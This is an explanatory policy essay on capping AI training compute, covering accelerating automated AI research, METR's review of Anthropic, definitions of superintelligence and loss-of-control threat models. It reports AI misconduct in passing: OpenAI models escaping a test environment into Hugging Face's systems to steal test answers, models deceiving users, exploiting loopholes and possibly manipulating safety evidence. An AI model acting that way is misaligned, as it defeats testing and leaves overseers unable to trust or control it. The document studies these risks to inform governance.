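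A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, finds three faults in the Critical level. First, OpenAI judges its own compliance, and the GPT-5.5 system card lists no outside evaluators for this category. Second, OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or "several months" precisely enough to measure. Third, the line comes too late, because seven months at five times the old speed would produce about three years' worth of progress. The third criticism applies only to the part of the level that measures past speed, since a superhuman research agent would trigger the level at once.

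### How progress could feed on itself

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let S be software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each FLOP, and let I be all the research effort spent so far. A common assumption is

S = I^r

so each doubling of total effort yields r doublings of efficiency. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so the effort per year rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

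If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is above 1, each takes less time than the last. The figures below assume that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

Taken literally, any r above 1 means that efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. In reality r would fall as researchers used up the good ideas, or efficiency would reach a physical limit, but efficiency might rise a thousandfold first. Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a rapid acceleration and a loop that fades out.

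The model so far leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power, and better software does not create more chips. A fuller version of yearly effort is

effort = L^a × E^(1 − a)

where L is research labour, human or AI, E is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. If E stays fixed while L grows with S, progress accelerates only if r × a is above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a value of 0.55 for a, taken from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. At that value r has to exceed 1.8. If labour and compute matter equally, r has to exceed 2.

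Better methods might also let a smaller experiment answer the same question, which would move the break-even point back towards 1. Companies also keep buying chips, so E is growing, and progress can accelerate even when the loop would fade on fixed hardware. A limit on research compute is therefore the most direct way to weaken the loop.

### Progress on long tasks

METR measures models' skill at well-specified, mostly software tasks by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks,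 models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The forum post on OpenAI's red line proposes that companies halt when METR's time horizon passes two working months, or about 330 hours. At the present rate, public models would reach that in about 13 months, around the end of 2027.

Tasks with checkable answers are only part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found, mostly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to work that is harder to check.

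Full automation also requires choosing among ideas and recognising a good result, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that AI research is fully automated. AI can greatly speed up a company's research well before then, while people still make those choices. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility, and found the company's staff survey too small and too vague to support its conclusions.

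### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of AI research comes from METR's unpaid review of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

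Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to the central estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with the first Mythos model, while the unreleased ones show a sustained faster trend.

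METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

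Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on automated AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

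In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Software is only one source of progress, so its growth has to speed up two to three times to double the total. Labour is only one input to software, and if experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster. She therefore estimates that researchers now work roughly ten times as fast, getting ten days' work done in each day. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, and hiring more people could probably never achieve it.

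Tadepalli disputes the explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and METR's point about training compute does not cover that. Once he allows for growth in experiment compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The two positions are closer than they look, because the extra experiments would have been much less useful without AI to design and run them. Still, Tadepalli's argument is important for policy, because if experiments drove much of the acceleration, regulators can slow it by limiting the compute available for them.

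Forecasts vary. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also reports that the writer Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Anthropic meets its threshold by expectation

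Anthropic rewrote the part of its share prospectus on automated AI research twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions.

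The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the doubling test concerns the company's pace and allows it to act on forecasts. A company that waited for benchmark trends would decide too late, because they lag behind the research that produces them.

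Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because the company has kept it private. It has not specified which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Even its past acceleration was hard to determine. In August Anthropic put it below twofold. METR calculated that figures in the private report imply 1.97-fold, and considers it plausible that the company's July models had already passed twofold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

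The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little when the uncertainty runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company setting its own safeguards can tolerate that uncertainty, but states could not if crossing the line obliged one of them to shut down training. They would need to agree on a benchmark and a baseline, and have access to unreleased models, before "twice the pace" could serve as a trigger.

### Why automated research is a natural target

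Anthropic's policy gives the simplest reason to target automated research, which is that acceleration in AI alone could very quickly bring on all the other threats on the company's list. People who fear engineered pandemics and people who fear rogue AI therefore both have reason to slow that acceleration.

Automated research also directly weakens the cap. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the pace raises the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 27-fold. If a capability now needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a cap of 10^25 would delay it by about 18 months at the slower rate and by less than six months at the faster one. With a cap of 10^24, the delay falls from 3.6 years to 14 months. At the slower rate, freezing training compute would cut the combined yearly gain from compute and efficiency from ninefold to threefold. With automated research, capped developers would gain 27-fold a year, much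 more than uncapped developers did before. These are Anthropic's round numbers, not measurements, but any large acceleration has the same effect.

People could also lose track of the research itself, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may lose visibility into processes that become difficult for any group of humans to understand and control. By then AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind safety assessments, so Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. A model that helps to train its successor could also pass on its own goals. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they put their limit so far below the frontier in order to stop before that point.

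Companies are unlikely to stop on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, on the grounds that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

### Why a cap on single runs misses most research

A cap applies to the largest training run, but companies find most of their better methods in much smaller ones. Suppose a company owns a million H100-equivalents (an invented total) and spends 64% of their computing time on improving its models. At full speed, that comes to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for 2,000 separate runs at a cap of 10^25 FLOP, or 20,000 at MIRI's limit of 10^24. A binding cap might even speed up this work, because chips reserved for one giant run would become free for experiments.

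Anthropic's record supports the objection, since the company sped up while training most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The objection has limits, because a low cap would still prevent full-scale tests of new methods. A cap could also prevent full automation if that requires a model trained with far more compute than today's models, but nobody knows whether it does. A cap on new pretraining would come too late if Larsen and colleagues are right that more post-training of existing models may be enough for full automation. MIRI's draft includes approval rules for smaller runs and restrictions on research to try to close these gaps.

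### Measures aimed at research

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan reports that they are not asking any company to slow down now. The statement came shortly after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

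The statement names automated research as the thing to control and leaves the method open. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published possible methods a week later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options, which they call tentative:

- a temporary pause, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
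- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, which would leave about 5% for everything else;
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, which outside assessors would judge.

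The age rule would weaken the loop without restricting training. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a sixth as long as the newest model can. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor. But inspectors would have to know which model did which work, and fixing a training program looks much like fixing any other program. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best of the four in principle, though hard to run well and open to abuse by a government.

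In November two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), turned the compute shares into a detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log all their computing work, classify it and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In the plan's illustration, a company that spends 64% of its compute on improving its models cuts that share to 19% and uses the freed compute to serve customers. Larsen and Dean count experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of AI for any of these as improving models, so the limit covers work that a cap on single training runs misses. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They think that is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a lasting agreement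 in place.

Tadepalli's equation gives a rough check on the size of the effect. Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% with labour unchanged would slow software progress to about 52% of its previous pace, roughly cancelling a doubling of that pace. The real slowdown should be greater, because AI researchers run on the same chips, so the cut would also reduce their number.

The plan depends on honest records. In the longer online version, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose disclosures every two weeks, including descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities. They concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, which might rent chips elsewhere or mislabel capability research. With extra auditing, they think they could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a firm that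 reported 15% might be using 21%.

| Measure | What it limits | What inspectors need to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | The largest run | Large groups of chips | Leaves most experiments alone |
| Limit on research compute | Experiments, training and AI research labour together | Logs of all computing work | Mislabelled work and outside chips |
| Older models only | The skill of AI researchers | Which model did which task | Research is hard to tell from other work |
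| Limit on assessed risk | Whatever makes development dangerous | Models, safeguards and internal plans | Depends on judgement |

A company could also obey a percentage limit and still speed up its research. If its stock of chips quadrupled, 15% of the new total would provide nearly as much research compute as 64% of the old total. To hold the pace down for more than a year or two, regulators would have to limit the amount of research compute as well as its share.

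## Superintelligence as the only target

Most people who want to slow automated AI research fear the system it could eventually produce. All four numerical bans already name superintelligence, and a treaty could make it the only target, leaving weapons advice, hacking and self-copying to other rules. But that would not settle where to set the cap, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Drafters can defend either 10^24 FLOP or a cap thousands of times higher as a way of preventing it.

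### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, defines it as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. He explains that a chess program does not qualify because it excels only at chess. Scher and colleagues' definition is stricter in one respect because it covers all cognitive tasks.

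OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) uses the term for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (quoted in the forum post *Linkpost governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*). The company's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that this makes intelligence depend on what people will pay for.

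A treaty could not rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", because some uses of the word specify no level of capability. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, Microsoft is pursuing "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that President Trump wants everyone to call AI in general "super intelligence".

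Article II of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition does not depend on comparing minds.

These definitions give different answers about the uneven systems that companies are now building. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). Yet a week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is intelligent but has become worse at many kinds of useful work. The table applies each definition to three imaginary systems.

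| Definition | Beats experts in mathematics only | Beats experts in research, hacking and persuasion, but not in ordinary work | Slightly better than people at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | No | No |
| Scher and colleagues | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No | No | No, this is AGI |
| *Article II* | Almost certainly not | Possibly | Possibly |

An AI that surpasses mathematicians is therefore not a superintelligence under any of these definitions. The middle column is more troubling, because a system that could do AI research and break into computers might build its successor or escape its developer while still being bad at booking travel. A treaty that applied only to systems superior in every kind of work would not cover it.

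*Article II* could cover such a system, but no inspector could safely test whether an AI is able to destroy humanity. The treaty therefore requires states to presume that any developer who trains above its limits without permission aims to build superintelligence. In practice the compute limit would then decide most cases, and the definition would matter mainly for dangerous systems built with less compute than the limit.

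### The argument for a single aim

Supporters of a single aim argue, first, that superintelligence is the only danger on the list that threatens everyone. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues think humanity can probably survive the other large risks they list, including mass unemployment, war, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and AI-supported dictatorship. An AI able to disempower people permanently would leave no second chance. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. The same year, Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

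These numbers are opinions about something unprecedented, and Scher and colleagues do not try to prove that a superintelligence would turn against people. They point out that developers cannot set a model's goals directly, and that current models deceive users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts. That is good evidence that control is unsolved, but weaker evidence that losing control would kill everyone. The other half of the claim is also open to doubt, because humanity could survive a disaster without recovering from it. For example, people would survive a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone, but they might never get rid of it.

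A second premise is that society can deal with lesser harms as they arise. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes one school of thought in which AI resembles the printing press or the internet, so people have time to adapt and ordinary policy works. OpenAI applies this view to AI at around today's level of capability, for which it wants almost no additional regulation, but treats superintelligence as a separate case.

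Several of the dangers examined so far cannot be handled "as they arise". Cloud companies can switch off a closed model after an accident, and software makers can repair a flaw after an attack, but DNA screening has to be in place before somebody orders a dangerous sequence, and nobody can recall published weights. The premise is more convincing if it means that measures other than a cap can handle these dangers, some of them in advance. Even then, governments have to adopt those measures. A state that signed a treaty on superintelligence but neglected DNA screening would leave its citizens exposed to the danger that screening is meant to prevent.

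The third premise is that a limit aimed only at superintelligence leaves useful AI alone. A hospital's diagnostic program or an ordinary chatbot, for example, would face no new rules. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in 2023 that regulators should not "water down" their focus by applying similar standards to technology far below superintelligence (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*).

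But a limit aimed only at superintelligence may still ban other work. Article I of the draft treaty prohibits activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement would give up beneficial capabilities, since nobody could train a new general model to help with drug discovery or mathematics if that took more than 10^24 FLOP. A much higher cap would allow nearly all such work, but it would also increase the risk that someone develops superintelligence without exceeding the cap.

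### A limit below the frontier for a danger above it

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that MIRI's limit is far below the compute used to train the frontier models of late 2025, although it describes those models as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

According to the post, someone worried about job losses would set the threshold so low that nobody trained a better model than those that already exist, because even small improvements matter to them. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence or something similarly dangerous, but it recommends the low threshold too because it can't tell where that danger begins. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard.

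MIRI has other reasons to think the cliff may be near. Testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do, and developers had already begun to admit that they could not rule out their models giving serious help with biological weapons. There were also early signs that AI was speeding up AI development. That evidence has since become much stronger, with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled.

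In its draft, MIRI is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce a superintelligence with existing methods. In the runs they monitor, inspectors would probably allow only methods from a list that existed before the agreement. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting, less obviously, that secretly developed methods cannot produce a superintelligence with that much compute.

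The comparison with driving supports caution, but it would justify a threshold of 10^23 as readily as one of 10^24. It also leaves out what would be lost by stopping. MIRI recognises that a threshold set too low would waste a great deal of value, but gives that loss little weight because it considers a threshold set too high so much worse.

### How one target gives a very high or a very low cap

A simple model helps to explain why people who fear the same system disagree so widely about the limit. Suppose states are deciding whether to raise a cap by one tenfold step. Let p be the chance that superintelligence first becomes possible within that step, V the value of everything else the extra compute would bring, and H the expected loss if somebody builds a superintelligence. H already takes account of the chance that people could control it. Raising the cap is worthwhile if

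V > p × H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the onset is equally likely to fall in any of the ten steps between 10^24 and 10^34 FLOP, so that p is 0.1. If H is nine times V, every step is worth taking and the cap rises to 10^34. If H is eleven times V, no step is worth taking and the cap stays at 10^24. A small disagreement about how bad superintelligence would be therefore changes the cap by a factor of ten billion.

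In reality, the benefits of extra compute probably shrink at some point, and most people think some steps are more likely than others, so a cap in the middle can make sense. But the model shows two distinct reasons for wanting a high cap. One person might think superintelligence is fairly safe. Another might fear it as much as MIRI does but be confident that no training run below, say, 10^28 FLOP could produce it. Evidence about the lower end of the range should matter a great deal to the second person and hardly at all to the first.

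A high cap would also need to be lowered regularly. If training a superintelligence takes 10^30 FLOP with today's methods and that requirement falls threefold a year, a cap of 10^29 FLOP would no longer prevent it after about two years.

### Estimates from the human brain

The methods for locating an onset between a failure and a pass do not work here, because no model passes. Researchers have instead reasoned from the one known example of general intelligence. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a person's brain would perform

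10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

while growing up and learning a profession. A single H100 runs at about the same speed and would take the same 30 years. Carlsmith considered brain speeds from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, and the total then ranges from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

MIRI's ban sets its limit at the central estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, although MIRI reached that number by a different route. Companies passed it years ago without producing a superintelligence. By this estimate, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four human lifetimes of computation, and training Grok 4 took about 500. Evidently, either present methods are much less efficient than the brain's, or the brain starts with a great deal that evolution has already worked out.

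The figure still matters, however. If Carlsmith is right about the brain's speed, it is physically possible to learn to be a competent scientist with 10^24 FLOP, and better methods could approach that. Anthropic now trains most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is within a hundredfold of the lifetime figure. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, in two to four years it will take only 10^24 FLOP to train a model with today's frontier abilities. The estimate therefore can't show that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is safe, but it does support MIRI's restrictions on research, without which the cap would have to keep falling.

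In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, drafted a report estimating the compute needed, with the methods of the time, for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimates ranged from the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, before adjustments, to roughly 10^41 FLOP. The high end was an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, in case developers had to repeat evolution's whole search. She gave little weight to either extreme and most to estimates in between, which scaled up the neural networks of 2020 to the size of a brain.

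Cotra's figures assume 2020 methods, so they need converting before they can be compared with a modern training run. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. If they improve tenfold a year, it is equivalent to 10^32. Models trained at that scale now write most of their developers' code and have helped to double the pace of research at Anthropic, which makes the upper half of Cotra's range look far too high. Her own timelines have shortened, and she now says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, the largest run would by then be about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the extrapolation held, the compute needed for superintelligence could not be much above that, and would be only slightly above Aguirre's limit.

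Both estimates concern AI that matches people or transforms the economy. Neither gives the extra compute needed to get from there to superintelligence. If AI researchers improved their own methods quickly enough, that extra compute might be close to zero.

### Estimates from scaling laws

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which starts from pretraining loss. They asked how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If a model could write a whole research paper that nobody could distinguish from a scientist's, it could presumably do the scientist's work, or at least the written part of it.

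Let d be the model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor. When an ideal judge reads human text, the evidence that a person and not the model wrote it grows by d per token on average, measured in natural logarithms. Starting from even odds, the judge is 90% sure once the evidence reaches ln 9, or about 2.2, which takes 2.2/d tokens. Real judges are worse. If they need s times as much text, a model can pass for human over K tokens when

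d = 2.2 × s / K

Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, training with 6 × 10^23 FLOP leaves an excess loss of about 0.24, and halving that excess takes about 90 times as much compute. The rough figures below come from that law.

| Text the model must sustain | Ideal judge (s = 1) | Judge who needs 10 times as much text | Judge who needs 100 times as much text |
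|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, about two pages | 10^37 FLOP | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens, a short research paper | 3 × 10^43 FLOP | 10^37 FLOP | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |

The answer varies by nineteen powers of ten depending on two assumptions that nobody can check well. Barnett and Besiroglu regarded such figures as upper bounds, because a model might do excellent research without ever passing for a human author. Recent mathematics supports this view, since models have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, using far less compute than most of the table's entries.

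The approach also only estimates human-level ability, not the distance beyond it, because a model that predicts human writing perfectly writes as well as people do. MIRI adds that loss means little until someone ties it to real abilities, and that scaling laws assume that methods and data stay the same. Scaling laws might support solid predictions after a halt that had stopped progress in methods, but they cannot do so now.

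OpenAI's loss figures confirm this weakness in the direct approach, which would treat GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2 as about equally close to doing a scientist's work. thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Ivanov finds in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among downloadable reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the downloadable frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of closed models, but if it held for them, even a complete freeze on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

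*Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) mentions a claim in new work that loss can be predicted at any scale. If that is right, loss could be predicted more exactly from compute, but the loss at which a model would become superintelligent would remain as uncertain as before.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to restrict how capable it becomes relative to people. They want limits on that gap that change over time, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

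OpenAI wants a limit partly because it thinks people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and it wants every leading company to make the same commitment. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify lifting a limit, whereas MIRI's halt is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence safely.

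Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models by perplexity, Pachocki's measure, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, and let society decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

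Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarks sarcastically that it is a pity nobody is in a position to do something about it. Both have a point, since a limit restrains no one if nobody has chosen its level and its own author can raise it. But OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one escaped its test environment, and the essay argues for shared rules because such pauses put a cautious company behind its rivals.

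Brock's essay, published two days later, undermines the idea of measuring a gap, though it isn't a direct reply. Like Lewis, Brock argues that test scores rank minds without measuring amounts of intelligence. He compares them to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Brock also quotes an earlier essay in which Altman claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that were true, a compute cap would also cap intelligence, but better methods have made models much more capable with the same compute.

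The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the classic answer to this kind of objection in 1904, when he found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. That justifies a ranking, though not equal units, and a ranking might be enough for a treaty. States could forbid any model that outperformed the best human experts in more than a stated number of fields, without deciding how much smarter it was. Such a rule would still apply only to models that developers had already trained. If human capabilities include what people achieve with AI tools, the limit would also rise as the models improved.

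Mowshowitz considers the OpenAI essay excellent but thinks it shows there is no plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that every known way of keeping people in charge alongside superintelligent AI is unstable or worse than handing control to it, so the only sound plan is not to build it. He thinks the gap between AI and people should be small, and that arguing about which larger gap to permit misses the problem.

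Other company leaders define the danger by a process instead of a level. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight while alignment remains uncertain. On the day of the OpenAI essay, Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he had earlier called for 60 days. The waiting period is the only one of these proposals with a number, and any company can check its own compliance. But it limits how quickly developers approach superintelligence without setting a level at which they must stop.

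## Misuse or loss of control as the reason for a cap

People who want a cap to prevent superintelligence mostly fear losing control of it, whereas a cap to prevent weapons advice or hacking would be justified by what people might do with AI. Two treaties with these different aims could both ban training above 10^25 FLOP and still need different rules on who may exceed the limit, what developers may publish, and how they may use a model before releasing it.

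*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, defines misuse as malicious or careless people causing a catastrophe with AI, and loss of control as AI disempowering humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with people's interests. The second definition leaves out smaller failures, such as a system escaping its developer's direction for a few days before someone stops it. The danger of misuse depends on who has access to a model, while loss of control can begin with a model that nobody outside the developer has used.

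### Exemptions and the MAGIC proposal

A state that fears terrorists will use AI to make a new pathogen has little reason to stop a secure government laboratory from training a model that it will never publish. Governments treat smallpox this way, allowing only two approved laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the remaining virus. But if the fear is that nobody can control the system, who trains it matters much less.

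Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that only a single international institution should be allowed to train models above a compute limit, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. It would be isolated from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and staff who leaked its secrets would risk prison. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with specialised scientific tools, such as medical ones. *Taking control* includes the same exemption for the consortium, but the treaty that Miotti drafted in the same period doesn't mention the consortium.

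Hausenloy and colleagues want the limit to prevent misaligned or runaway systems, and they argue that people can largely control smaller models through oversight. Exempting an international consortium fits a fear of misuse, but it is harder to justify when the aim is to prevent loss of control. If states set the limit so low that crossing it is clearly safe, governments will want to cross it for their own projects and will have no safety reason not to. If states set it where crossing could be disastrous, crossing it inside the consortium could be just as disastrous, because an international staff does not change the goals a system acquires in training.

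Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium start with models about as capable as the largest existing ones, rebuild them in designs that people can understand better, and make them more capable only after proving them safe. But if proof of safety is the condition, states could let any developer that provides it exceed the cap, whether or not it belongs to the consortium. Letting only the consortium exceed the cap would still help, because inspectors would have only one site to check and no competitor could force the consortium to hurry.

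How much those advantages are worth depends on why developers would lose control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have a 5% chance of building a system that escapes them. If each failure would come from that company's own carelessness, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

and a single project with the same 5% chance is much safer. But if all ten use methods with the same hidden flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the risk is 5% with ten projects or with one. An exemption therefore makes some sense to people who think the main problem is a careless race. It makes little sense to those who think the methods themselves don't work.

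Scher and colleagues at MIRI hold the second view. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Their draft therefore exempts certain kinds of work, such as medical technology, but not trusted institutions. Governments must obey the same limits as companies, and any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

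As a compromise, states that set a cautious cap could give a consortium a second, higher limit for safety research. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none of these has permanently escaped human control. A consortium that trained at 10^25 FLOP with the methods of that time would not create anything much more dangerous. But it would be working behind the frontier, and Hausenloy and colleagues want it to be the world's only advanced laboratory.

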